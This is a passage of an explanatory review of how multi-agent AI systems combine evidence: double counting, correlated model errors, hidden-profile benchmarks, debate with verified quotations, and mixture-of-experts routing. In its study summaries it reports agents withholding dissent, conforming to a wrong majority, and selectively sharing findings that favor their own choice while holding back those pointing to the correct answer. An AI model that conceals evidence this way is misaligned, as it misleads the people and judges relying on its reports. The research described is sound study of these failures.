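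Bara calls a report that adds no information to the reports already received an "epistemic Sybil". The name comes from the Sybil attack, in which one participant in a computer network pretends to be many. Epistemic Sybils can arise without any intent to deceive, such as when an AI system has one agent summarize a document and another critique the summary, then counts both outputs as support for the document's claim.

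The theorem rules out a perfect method for recognizing shared ancestry from the reports, but an imperfect method can still be useful. Two reports that contain the same unusual mistake probably have a common origin. Clues like this can be right most of the time, but a rule that relies on them will sometimes discard independent confirmation or accept a well-disguised copy as independent.

Bara also gives an upper limit that holds for any set of reports. Reports derived only from one root can't together contain more information about the answer than the root does. If a memo leaves the company's revenue uncertain by 50 million dollars, no number of agents can remove that uncertainty by rereading the memo.

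### Tests with one memo and with many

Bara tested the theory with more than 20,000 calls to the small Claude model. Each memo gave one division's revenue, a second's as a percentage of the first's, and a third's as growth over the previous quarter. The model had to work out the total. Bara invented the companies so that the model could not already know the answers. Bara also added a random error to each memo, so even a perfect reading would usually miss the true revenue.

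Bara then used several methods to combine the reports into a 95% interval, which should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true revenue. The table shows coverage over 300 companies as the number of reports on a single memo rose from 1 to 32.

| Assumption about the reports | Highest coverage | Lowest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All errors are independent | 0.940 | 0.263 |
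| Reports share the memo's error | 0.940 | 0.850 |
| Reports share the memo's error, and reading errors are correlated | 0.953 | 0.940 |

The coverage of the method that assumed independence fell from 0.940 with one report to 0.263 with 32. Its intervals became narrower with each report, as if each came from a new memo, but the estimates hardly improved. Averaging 32 reports instead of using one reduced the variance of the error by only 18%. If the reading errors had been independent, the variance would have fallen by about 65%.

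Bara decided to test the correction for correlated reading errors only after seeing the simpler correction fall short. That would normally be a reason for caution, but Bara estimated the correlation from 100 other companies, so the improvement in the last row does not come just from fitting the same data.

In a second experiment, Bara kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos. With one memo, coverage was 0.400 for the method that assumed independence and 0.860 for the one that allowed for the shared memo. The gap shrank as the number of memos rose, and when every report had its own memo, coverage was 0.927 for both methods. So the number of reports did not cause the low coverage. The model's correlated mistakes also seem to have been mostly specific to individual memos. If it had made the same mistake on every memo, assuming independence would have produced intervals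 that were much too narrow even with 16 memos.

The exact figures probably don't apply to other systems. A stronger model would make fewer arithmetic mistakes on these memos, and one that made none would return the same total 32 times. Those 32 reports would provide no more evidence than one, so the more accurately a model reads, the more important it is to know that its reports share a memo.

### Removing reports that look alike

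Developers sometimes try to avoid double counting by removing reports that resemble each other. Bara tested a version that turns each report's explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, groups explanations with similar lists, and counts each group as one piece of evidence.

For each of 200 companies, the method received four reports, based either on one memo or on four separate memos. Bara replaced the model's explanations with prepared texts whose wording was either similar or different, and left the revenue estimates unchanged. The wording changed the number of groups by 1.43 on average, while going from one memo to four changed it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

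The method therefore made both kinds of mistake. With a threshold chosen on other data, it merged 62% of the pairs of reports that came from different memos but had similar wording, and separated 85% of the pairs that came from the same memo but had different wording. No other threshold lowered both error rates. The coverage of the method's intervals was 12.5 points lower when reports on the same memo had different wording than when they had similar wording.

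This is weaker evidence against the method than it may seem. The prepared texts described the general structure of the task and nothing from the particular memo, so no method that reads only those texts could have found the number of memos. Real explanations would quote figures from the memo, which might reveal a good deal about which reports share one. Bara describes the experiment as a deliberately artificial stress test. It does show that a change of wording is enough to defeat this kind of filter, but we don't yet know how often this happens in ordinary use.

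### Finding copiers from a long record

A single pair of reports may not reveal copying, but hundreds of pairs often can. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a method for detecting when websites copy facts from each other without saying so, relying mainly on shared mistakes. Two sites that give the right author for a book may have each found it independently, but there are many ways to be wrong, so independent sites will rarely make the same mistake.

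Let ε be the probability that an independent value is wrong, n the number of possible wrong values, and c the share of a copier's values that are copied. The method starts with prior odds that one of two sites copies from the other and multiplies them by a factor for each item that both sites list. The last column uses ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8, the settings in the main test.

| What the two sites give | Factor | Value |
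|---|---|---|
| The same right value | 1 − c + c/(1 − ε) | 1.2 |
| The same wrong value | 1 − c + cn/ε | about 400 |
| Different values | 1 − c | 0.2 |

One shared mistake is therefore far stronger evidence of copying than many shared correct answers. On multiple-choice questions with only three wrong options, the factor for a shared mistake would be about 12.

Detecting copying and identifying wrong values each depend on the other, so the method from Dong and colleagues alternates between them. It starts with a rough estimate of which sources copy, takes a vote that discounts likely copies, uses the results to improve the estimate, and repeats until the answers stop changing.

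The discount allows for copiers contributing some values of their own. Suppose three sites give the same value, and each pair has a 40% chance of being connected by copying. The first site counts as one vote. The second counts as 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.68, and the third as 0.68² ≈ 0.46, because it may have copied from either of the others. The total is 2.14 votes, close to the 2.08 that Dong and colleagues get by working through every possible pattern of copying.

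They tested the method on 877 online bookstores, which gave conflicting lists of authors for 1,263 books. For 100 of the books, they knew the correct list from the cover.

| Method | Books with the correct authors |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Votes weighted by estimated accuracy | 79% |
| Votes discounted for copying | 83% |
| Both | 87% |

A test on 100 books is too small to distinguish the last three methods well, but their advantage over a majority vote is clear. Across all the books, the combined method and the majority vote chose different authors for 143. The combined method was right on 119 of those, and the majority vote on 15. The bookstores that others copied most were not especially reliable, and a majority vote among the ten most copied got only 58% of the books right.

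Weighting sites by accuracy without checking for copying can give worse results than a plain majority vote, as it did in simulations where most sites were copiers. If many sites copy the same mistake, it wins the vote. Those sites then look accurate, so the rule gives them more weight the next time.

Deliberate copiers can also avoid detection by mixing in values of their own. Dong and colleagues simulated a group that tried to impose one false value against 25 other sources. Even 1,000 members failed if they copied everything from one another. Six were enough if they copied half of their values and chose the rest at random, and four were enough if they copied 80% of their values from a member that was right about everything else. Imposing five false values this way took more than 700 members.

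Detecting copying is also slow when there are many sources. *Scaling up Copy Detection*, by Li, Dong and colleagues, reports that existing techniques could make finding the true values 10 to 100 times slower. A long record is less useful for AI models that retrieve different documents for each question.

### Mistakes that different models share

The bookstore method works because independent sources rarely make the same mistake, but language models often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another, with more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions on each. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions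 had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company shared more mistakes, by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger one, where a shared base architecture added another 8 points. Using models from different companies therefore helps only a little. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

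More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging, but some of the effect may come from the questions. Accurate models mostly fail on the hardest questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong answer, or on questions where the answer key is wrong and the models are right. Random guessing is also a low baseline for comparison, since people and models both tend to pick certain wrong answers.

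When combining answers, how often models make the same errors matters more than why they do. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options, and they give the same answer. If their errors are independent, that answer is right 98% of the time. Now suppose both are wrong on 10% of questions, rather than the 4% expected under independence, and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. They are then both right on 70% of questions and agree on a wrong answer on 6%, so an answer they agree on is right 92% of the time. A rule that assumes independence would therefore underestimate the chance that the shared answer is wrong by a factor of about four.

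Shared mistakes also distort the results when one model judges another. Kim and colleagues used some of the models to mark the others' answers, counting an answer as right if it matched the judge's own. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as right, and the overestimate was often larger for models from its own company. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

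Kim and colleagues gave the models questions without documents, so shared documents can't explain the shared mistakes. A system that gives each model a different document still has to allow for mistakes that come from the models themselves, which a record of the documents they read would not reveal.

### Telling a model to count each source once

If a language model combines the reports, the simplest way to prevent double counting is to tell it to count each source only once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested such an instruction in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, using problems whose correct answers they could calculate exactly.

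Each problem concerned a yes/no claim with a prior of 25%, 50% or 75%. Each of two sources judged the claim correctly with probability a, then issued three reports. Each report had a probability e of stating the opposite of the source's judgment. Shao and colleagues chose a and e so that any single report was right 65% of the time and the correlation δ between reports from the same source was 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. Reports from the same source are as independent as reports from different sources when δ = 0, and identical when δ = 1.

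The exact posterior allows for both views that each source might have held. For a source with three yes reports, the probability of seeing those reports is

a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³ if the claim is true, and

(1 − a)(1 − e)³ + ae³ if it is false.

At δ = 0.3, a is 0.749 and e is 0.199, and these probabilities come to 0.387 and 0.135. Their ratio is 2.87, so with an even prior, the three reports make the claim 74% likely. Counting only one of them would give 65%, and treating all three as independent would give 86%. The posterior odds for all six reports are the prior odds multiplied by the ratios for the two sources.

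On the log-odds scale, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 3 independent reports at δ = 0, 1.70 at δ = 0.3, 1.27 at δ = 0.6 and 1 at δ = 1. The formula for the effective number gives 1.88 at δ = 0.3 and 1.36 at δ = 0.6, so it is a good approximation for yes/no reports.

Shao and colleagues gave four models 2,976 of these problems, with all the relevant probabilities in the prompt. Each model answered once without and once with an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source and treat it as 65% reliable. The table shows the average squared distance from the exact posterior, so lower is better, and a positive change means the instruction made the answers worse.

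| Model | δ = 0, no instruction | δ = 0, with instruction | Change at δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.014 | 0.043 | −0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.079 | 0.065 | −0.003 |

The instruction made Opus and Sol do worse because, without it, they already came within 0.001 of the exact posterior on all but one or two of the problems. With it, they followed the rule just as precisely and ignored two-thirds of the reports. At δ = 0, where those reports were fully informative, this raised their expected Brier score by about a third.

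Haiku gave too much weight to agreeing reports at every level of dependence, δ. At δ = 1, it treated three identical reports as worth almost three independent ones, and the instruction corrected nearly all of the error. At δ = 0, the same instruction made Haiku's answers worse because it removed more weight than Haiku had wrongly added. The instruction went from harmful to helpful somewhere between δ = 0.3 and δ = 0.6.

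Luna often just repeated the prior. The instruction improved its answers at δ = 0, but not because it followed the rule. Luna gave the rule's answer on only one of the 415 problems at that level where that answer differed from the prior. Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly and did worse, so checking whether a model follows the instruction would be a poor test of whether the instruction helps.

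Part of the harm comes from counting only each source's earliest report. If that report says yes and the source's other two say no, the source still counts as a yes. Shao and colleagues calculated that giving each source one vote, based on the majority of its reports, would have an average error of 0.019 at δ = 0, compared with 0.045 for using the earliest report. At δ = 0.3, the errors would be 0.005 and 0.024. They did not test the majority version on the models.

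They did test a gentler note, which said that copies add nothing, that separate reports from one source may add something, and that the model should avoid giving them too much or too little weight. For these four models, the note did not increase the average error by more than 0.0002 at any level of dependence. But it helped less where help was most needed. At δ = 1, it reduced Haiku's error by 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the instruction to count each source once.

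Opus and Sol needed the probabilities to give their near-perfect answers, and a real system rarely has them. In a follow-up on 998 of the problems, Shao and colleagues replaced the exact dependence with a verbal description. Opus was then within 0.001 of the exact posterior on 319 problems and Sol on 435, down from all 998 for both. Some loss was unavoidable because the description left out information used to compute the exact answer.

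Bara's measurements show that the right instruction depends heavily on the readers. With the correlated mistakes that Bara found, 32 reports on one memo were worth 1.2 independent ones, so counting the memo once would have lost very little. If the model's mistakes had been independent, the same reports would have been worth 2.85, and counting the memo once would have lost most of their value. The reports have the same source in both cases, so someone also has to measure how the readers' mistakes are related.

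A developer who can't measure this can still test an instruction directly. Shao and colleagues recommend giving the model questions with known outcomes, with and without the instruction, and comparing the Brier scores. The difference estimates how much the instruction helps or harms, without requiring the exact posterior. The test needs more questions than a comparison with exact answers would, because chance affects the outcomes. The developer should repeat it whenever the model or the prompt changes.

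## Passing on the evidence instead of a probability

Knowing which reports share a root prevents double counting, but it can't add information the reports leave out. In Chu and Shen's connector example, both agents correctly report a 50% chance of a match whether or not the connectors match, so no weighting of their reports can distinguish the two cases.

### What a probability leaves out

Chu and Shen call the information lost in this way the reporting loss. It is the lowest average log loss that anyone could achieve from the sources' probabilities, minus the lowest that anyone could achieve from their evidence:

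reporting loss = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U).

Here Y is the answer, S is the evidence that all sources share, U is their private evidence, and P is the set of probabilities they would report if they made no mistakes. H, the conditional entropy, is the lowest average log loss possible with the information after the bar. The reporting loss can't be negative, because anyone who has the evidence can calculate the probabilities. In the connector example, the best forecast from the probabilities is always 50%, with a log loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The evidence reduces this to zero, so the reporting loss is 0.69, the most it can be for a yes/no question.

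If the private evidence is independent given the answer and the shared evidence, the reporting loss is zero and Bordley's formula recovers the right probability. Chu and Shen confirmed this with three agents that each read a private sensor. For two Qwen models, the formula gave the exact probability for all 32 combinations of readings.

The formula did much worse on a fuller version of the connector task, in which a product also had to meet the order's requirements for capacity and temperature. Pooled probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When a fixed rule forwarded the specifications to a model instead, the model got all 60 right. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so the errors came from the format of the messages. Always answering no would have scored about as well as pooling, since only 18 of the 64 possible combinations of order and product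 match. The probabilities were still better forecasts than the base rate, with a log loss of 0.48 compared with about 0.59.

Chu and Shen then varied the reporting loss from 0 to 0.69 across nine versions of a task in which two code digits mean something only in combination. For the larger Qwen model, the difference in log loss between pooled probabilities and a reader that had all the facts was always within 0.02 of the reporting loss. The smaller model fitted the theory less well, partly because it often misused the facts. In three versions where a perfect reader would have a log loss of 0.30, it scored between 0.46 and 0.54 even with all the facts.

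Calculating the reporting loss requires knowing how the evidence relates to the answers, and nobody knows this exactly for company filings or news stories. For questions about these, the reporting loss is more useful for explaining why pooling fails than as a number. For instance, InfoDelphi's forecasters did worse when they exchanged probabilities without explanations.

### Asking before answering

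A source that forwards facts has to know which ones to send. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent had an error code and another had a manual that listed, for 16 or 64 codes, whether the machine needed service. Messages could contain at most 64 tokens in total. When the agent with the manual had to send entries without knowing the code, it could fit only seven, which included the right one in 29 of 100 cases. The reader had to guess in the other 71 and got 74 of the 100 right. When the agent with the code asked first, the reader got all 100 right. If both agents knew the code from the start, asking made no difference.

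In theory, asking a question can save a great deal of communication. Without one, a message that reliably covers every possible code must grow in proportion to the number of entries. A question about one of 64 entries takes 6 bits, and the yes/no reply takes 1.

The advantage disappeared when Chu and Shen compressed the manual, because all 64 entries then fitted into the message and the reader answered every case correctly. Asking also requires more computation. The larger Qwen model needed three calls instead of one and processed about 12,200 tokens instead of 4,700. Asking didn't help a small Gemma model, which failed to send the code in 32 of 50 exchanges and got 35 cases right, compared with 37 without asking.

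### Hidden profiles

The agent with the error code knows that it needs something from the other agent, but a group's members often don't know that anyone has a fact they lack. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, tasks in which the facts everyone knows favor a wrong option and the facts that only one member knows favor the right one.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two had four of each. In some groups, every student read all of these points. In the rest, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. Each student got a different two, so the group together still had all eight.

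Candidate A won in 83% of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, but in only 18% of the 38 groups whose members had each read only part of the material. Discussion did not correct the members' one-sided information, even though the students knew that others might have read different things. In the groups where most members initially favored candidate B, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. Seven groups with divided information chose A, and all of them happened to include at least two members who preferred A from the start.

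Stasser and Titus offer two explanations. People tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, and a fact that more people know is more likely to come up. If each member mentions a fact they know with probability 0.3, a fact known to one member comes up 30% of the time, while one known to all four comes up 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the time. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, confirmed that groups of three talked more about shared facts than private ones. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much private information they discussed.

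### HiddenBench

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles for language models. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate. All four know that the town to the east has shelter and volunteers. Only one knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to that town, and only one other knows that a fire is blocking the truck.

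Across 15 models, groups chose the right option 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67% in groups and 98% alone with all the facts. Larger groups did worse. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 points with three agents, 25 with four and less than 1 with seven, although the larger groups were tested on only five tasks each.

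Li and colleagues tried several remedies on 18 of the tasks.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| One agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

In the structured exchange, each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. It then summarizes the strongest evidence and votes. The models did almost perfectly when all the facts were disclosed, so they could use the facts once they had them.

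The size of the improvements is less certain. On the benchmark's four-agent tasks, GPT-4.1 scored about 32% after ordinary discussion, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55% on the whole benchmark. The figures of 3.7% and 17.3% are so much lower that the 18 tasks must have been unusually hard or run under different conditions. Hidden-profile tasks also give the structured exchange an advantage it would not have elsewhere, because the option that leads at first is nearly always wrong, so criticizing it nearly always helps.

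### Where the facts disappear

Newer models still have this problem. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, ran the HiddenBench tasks with three models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with its extended reasoning turned off. DeepSeek's groups voted for the right option in 25% of discussions, although the same model was right 90% of the time when given all the facts. A fresh copy of the model was right 26% of the time after reading the full transcript, which is worse than the 36% it scored from the question alone.

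In the DeepSeek discussions, agents stated only 1.7% of the private facts in full. This figure probably misses facts that the agents paraphrased. The standard prompt also told agents to write only one or two sentences, which probably reduced how many facts they shared. When Imel and colleagues asked agents to state their evidence before making a recommendation, the accuracy of answers based on the transcript rose by 31 points for a small Llama model but did not change detectably for a small Qwen model.

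An agent may also keep quiet because the others disagree with it. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, describe this with a simple mathematical model:

1. An agent whose private answer differs from the visible majority states the majority's answer with probability c.
2. If it does so, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a.
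3. Otherwise it states its own answer. Disagreement leads agents to reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which this moves them towards the right answer.

When almost everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the small share of agents with the right answer by 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ. This share grows only if c is below

c* = γ / (γ + a).

For example, with a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, c* is 0.55, so a correct minority can win over the others only if agents hide their disagreement less than 55% of the time.

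Mansuri and colleagues tested nine language models in groups of five agents that had to choose the stronger of two job candidates. A typical agent saw four findings in favor of the weaker candidate and three in favor of the stronger one. If five such agents had pooled their findings, 11 would have favored the stronger candidate and 8 the weaker one. In each of three rounds, every agent published a recommendation and could share one private finding. The researchers also asked each agent privately in each round what it would answer if nobody else could see.

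Agents withheld disagreement more often when they were instructed to value agreement, and discussion helped less the further c rose above c*. The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench and on a test of medical diagnosis, but not clearly on questions that need several documents. When Mansuri and colleagues forced agents always to state the majority's answer, the benefit of discussion almost disappeared. Forbidding agents to state the majority's answer helped only one of four models.

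Models that reason at length before answering withheld their answers less often, but they tended to share findings that supported their own choice and hold back those that pointed to the correct one. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, more often shared enough evidence to settle the question, and it gained more from discussion. Groups also recovered from a wrong majority more often than the equations predict, and they did so when private findings reached the shared record. The equations track only answers, so they leave out the evidence that members share, which may be the most useful part of a discussion.

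Facts that agents do mention may disappear from later rounds of discussion. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, used GPT-5 to divide the background of 1,044 news issues into short facts and mark those that could change someone's judgment. They distributed the facts among agents with opposing views and recorded which facts appeared in any agent's message in each round. The table shows the share of important facts that remained when every agent could read all the others' messages.

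| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 66% | 44% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 | 85% | 73% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 92% | 80% | 72% |

On 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit, the losses were smaller for all three models. The measure counts a fact as lost if no agent repeats it in that round, and an agent that has already stated a fact has little reason to state it again, so the decline overstates how much information the whole discussion lost. But it shows what a system would lose if it kept only the final messages, for example by passing a summary or a last answer to a judge.

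### Choosing which facts to keep

Since groups neglect private facts, an obvious remedy is to give priority to facts that few agents have mentioned. This works well on HiddenBench, where Imel and colleagues found that a small Qwen model was right 91% of the time when given only the private facts and 6% when given only the shared ones. The result doesn't show whether rare facts are useful in general, because hidden profiles are designed so that the private facts are the helpful ones.

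Imel and colleagues therefore built 60 tasks in which either kind of fact could be private. Each task had five facts that supported the right option, three that favored a rival, and four that were irrelevant, all of them true. In one task, a hospital chooses a scanner supplier, and one rival has a perfect record on electrical safety but took nine days to respond when scanners urgently needed repair.

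In the classic hidden profile, where the supporting facts are private and the misleading ones shared, keeping the rarest facts gave 90% to 97% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 18% and 40% when the supporting facts were shared and the misleading ones private. On average, this rule was no better than keeping facts at random. Keeping the facts relevant to the decision did better on average, but it scored 20 to 32 points lower than keeping the rarest facts in the classic hidden profile, because misleading facts are relevant too. Under every rule, accuracy depended mainly on how strongly the kept facts favored the right option.

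Each line of the notes began with the names of the agents who had stated the fact, and these names also affected accuracy. In the classic hidden profile, DeepSeek was right 73% of the time with all the facts and the names, and 97% of the time without the names. The model apparently gave extra weight to facts that four agents had stated, even though the experimenters had given all four the same sentence. This is double counting again, with facts instead of answers. The extra weight sometimes helped, when the shared facts happened to be the useful ones. In that case, removing the names lowered the small Qwen model's accuracy by 11 points.

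### Controlling the discussion

Another approach is to decide during the discussion who should speak and about what. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) describe a controller that tracks how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, and whether recent messages contain anything new. It can ask an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, or supply a fact nobody has mentioned. For challenges and explanations, it picks the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's. For new facts, it picks the agent that has spoken least, which is a reasonable guess at who still has something to say.

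Babu and colleagues report that the controller improved accuracy on hidden profiles across 12 models and sometimes beat agents that had all the facts from the start. They also prove that in each round, with a probability set in advance, the proposed action scores within a calibrated distance of the best available one. However, the score measures things like uncertainty and repetition, not whether the group is right. To check an action, the system also has to try all the alternatives and see how the agents respond, and by then it could simply take the best one.

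Giving agents access to the evidence may help more than managing what they say. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of agents with and without a document retrieval tool on questions that require several facts. Retrieval cut the share of wrong answers from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the group size from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and larger groups abandoned correct minority answers more often.

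Pitre and colleagues also labeled the errors in 3,211 failed discussions and 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors were equally common in both, at 35%, but failures to correct an earlier mistake appeared in 94% of the failed discussions and 37% of the successful ones. Some of that difference follows by definition, since a discussion that ends with a wrong answer has not corrected its mistakes. But the equal rate of reasoning errors means that successful groups also went wrong and then recovered.

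### Debate over a hidden text

Debaters have a reason to bring out facts that the other side would prefer to leave out. Researchers tested this with passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes the setup, in which two debaters read the passage and argue for opposing answers, while the judge sees only the debate. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate could beat consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer, because debate brought evidence from the passage to the judge.

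A judge who can't see the passage also can't tell whether a debater has invented a quotation. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters marked their quotations, and a program compared each one with the passage. It labeled exact matches as verified and the rest as unverified, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations. Each debater could write 150 words per argument and a lone consultant could write 300, so that the judge read about the same amount in both cases.

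A verified quotation lets the judge know that the words come from the passage without having to read it or trust the debater. It does not show that the passage is correct or that the debater has quoted it fairly. A debater arguing for the rival scanner supplier could accurately quote the safety record and leave out the nine-day wait for repairs. The judge then depends on the other debater to quote what was left out.

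*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) acknowledges that debate may not bring out everything the debaters know, and that judges may have done well partly because the debaters arguing for wrong answers made mistakes. The judges also started with no strong opinion on the question, which made them easier to inform than judges who have already made up their minds.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and images, where debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton's team regarded the hidden passage and verified quotations as a limitation, because they make it hard to tell how much debate helps in other ways. Carro's own experiments also suggest that debate helps more when the judge lacks evidence, since the model judges that gained little from it probably knew the relevant facts already. This is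 fairly encouraging for a system whose sources have read different documents, because its judge lacks the evidence and a debate with quotations can supply it.

### Checking answers where their reasoning diverges

Reading every argument in full takes a judge a long time, and most of what it reads may not be in dispute. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, describe a system called AgentAuditor that shows the judge mainly the points where the agents part ways:

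1. A model divides each agent's reasoning into short steps.
2. The system merges steps with similar meanings into a tree. Agents that reason alike share a branch, and the tree splits where their steps differ.
3. At each split, a judge model reads the steps that led there and the next few steps on each branch. It picks the branch with the better facts and logic.
4. If the judge is not confident enough, the system keeps several branches open and compares them in full at the end.

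Ten agents that repeat the same mistake therefore give the judge only one argument to evaluate. The judge's input still includes the number of agents supporting each branch, and language models tend to favor the majority. To counter this, Yang and colleagues trained the judge on past cases where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, and rewarded it for choosing the correct branch at the first disagreement. Across five kinds of multi-agent system, AgentAuditor was up to 5 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote and up to 3 points more accurate than an ordinary model judge.

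Because the minority is right in every training case, the judge could learn to prefer small groups over good arguments. Merging similar steps could also cause errors, because it relies on the same kind of comparison that failed in Bara's experiment when the wording changed. Two calculations that differ in a single digit may look almost identical and end up on the same branch.

The main tests used mathematics problems and exam questions, which contain everything needed to answer them, so the judge could check a disputed step by working it out. But if two agents disagree because only one has read a company's latest filing, working through their steps won't show which is right. The judge would need the filing, or at least a verified quotation from it.

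## Routing a question to the model trained on relevant data

The agents in the last section had received different documents. Models also differ in what they learned during training, and a system with information about these differences can choose a model before any of them answers.

### Mixtures of experts

This idea is much older than today's language models. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, trained several small neural networks, which they called experts, together with a gate, another network that decides how much weight each expert gets. The gate receives the same input as the experts. It computes a score xᵢ for each expert and turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

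pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

The same formula turns a language model's token scores into probabilities. Here, the weights depend only on the input and on what the gate has learned about which experts do well on similar inputs, not on the experts' own confidence.

Training uses examples with a known correct output d. If expert i produces the output oᵢ, its share of the credit for the example is

hᵢ = pᵢ exp(−½‖d − oᵢ‖²) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(−½‖d − oⱼ‖²),

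where ‖d − oᵢ‖² is the squared distance between its output and the correct one. Each training step moves the experts' outputs towards d, with larger adjustments for experts with more credit, and moves the gate's weights towards the credit shares. Suppose two experts start with equal weights and have squared errors of 1 and 4. Their shares are 0.82 and 0.18, so the better expert learns more from the example and gets more weight on similar inputs. Small early differences can therefore grow into specialization.

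Jacobs and colleagues tested the method on recordings of four vowels by 75 speakers. The mixtures recognized 90% of the vowels from new speakers, as ordinary networks did, but needed only about half as many passes through the training data. Only two or three experts kept any noticeable weight. In one run, one expert separated one pair of similar vowels and two others separated the other pair, although nobody had specified this division.

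### Experts inside language models

Many language models now use mixtures of experts, mainly to save computation. At each layer, a gate picks a few experts for each token and skips the rest. These experts are parts of one network, and developers usually train them together on the same data. A single sentence can pass through many combinations of experts, so it is hard to trace an answer to any one of them.

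Ordinary training also does little to make the experts divide the data by subject. Developers often add a penalty for using some experts much more than others, which discourages sending everything on a common subject to one expert. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) reports no clear match between tasks and experts, with or without this penalty. Rewarding the model for sending each task to its own expert produced a much clearer match, with similar accuracy.

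Researchers disagree about what the experts specialize in. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that most perform narrow operations such as handling word forms or grammar, though a few in the middle and later layers deal with a subject such as patent and legal citations. Identifying such an expert would still not show which legal documents it was trained on.

Learned gates may also be worse than a simple rule based on where the data came from. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) trained small models on a mixture of clearly separate kinds of text, and a fixed rule that assigned experts by kind of text did better than every learned gate tested. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) replaced the experts a gate had chosen with other sets and measured the probability the model then gave to the next token of a correct solution. The gates chose much worse sets for tokens where the model's prediction was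 uncertain, which are probably the ones where a good choice matters most.

### Weighting experts by how far their data reduced uncertainty

A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts a number and gives a variance for its prediction. It starts from a prior variance, which falls for inputs similar to those in its training data. Because the method is slow on large datasets, researchers sometimes divide the data among many Gaussian processes and combine their predictions. The simplest way is to weight each prediction by one over its variance, but one overconfident expert can then ruin the result. Cao and Fleet (2014), in *Generalized Product of Experts for Automatic and Principled Fusion*, therefore multiply that weight by how far the expert's data reduced its uncertainty:

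βᵢ = ½ log(σ²_prior / σᵢ²),

where σᵢ² is the expert's variance after training. If the prior variance is 1, an expert whose variance is still 0.98 gets a β of 0.01, and one whose variance has fallen to 0.10 gets 1.15. An expert that has learned nothing relevant to the question gets zero.

This is still a form of confidence, but the expert has to earn it from data. For a question x, the variance is

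σᵢ² = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σ²_noise I)⁻¹k,

where k(x, x) is the prior variance, k lists the similarity of x to each training input, K contains the similarities among the training inputs, and σ²_noise is the noise in the data. If the expert has no data similar to x, k is zero and the variance stays at its prior value.

Deisenroth and Ng (2015), in *Distributed Gaussian Processes*, use the same β and add a correction for the prior, much like the one in Bordley's formula:

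1/σ² = Σ βᵢ/σᵢ² + (1 − Σ βᵢ)/σ²_prior.

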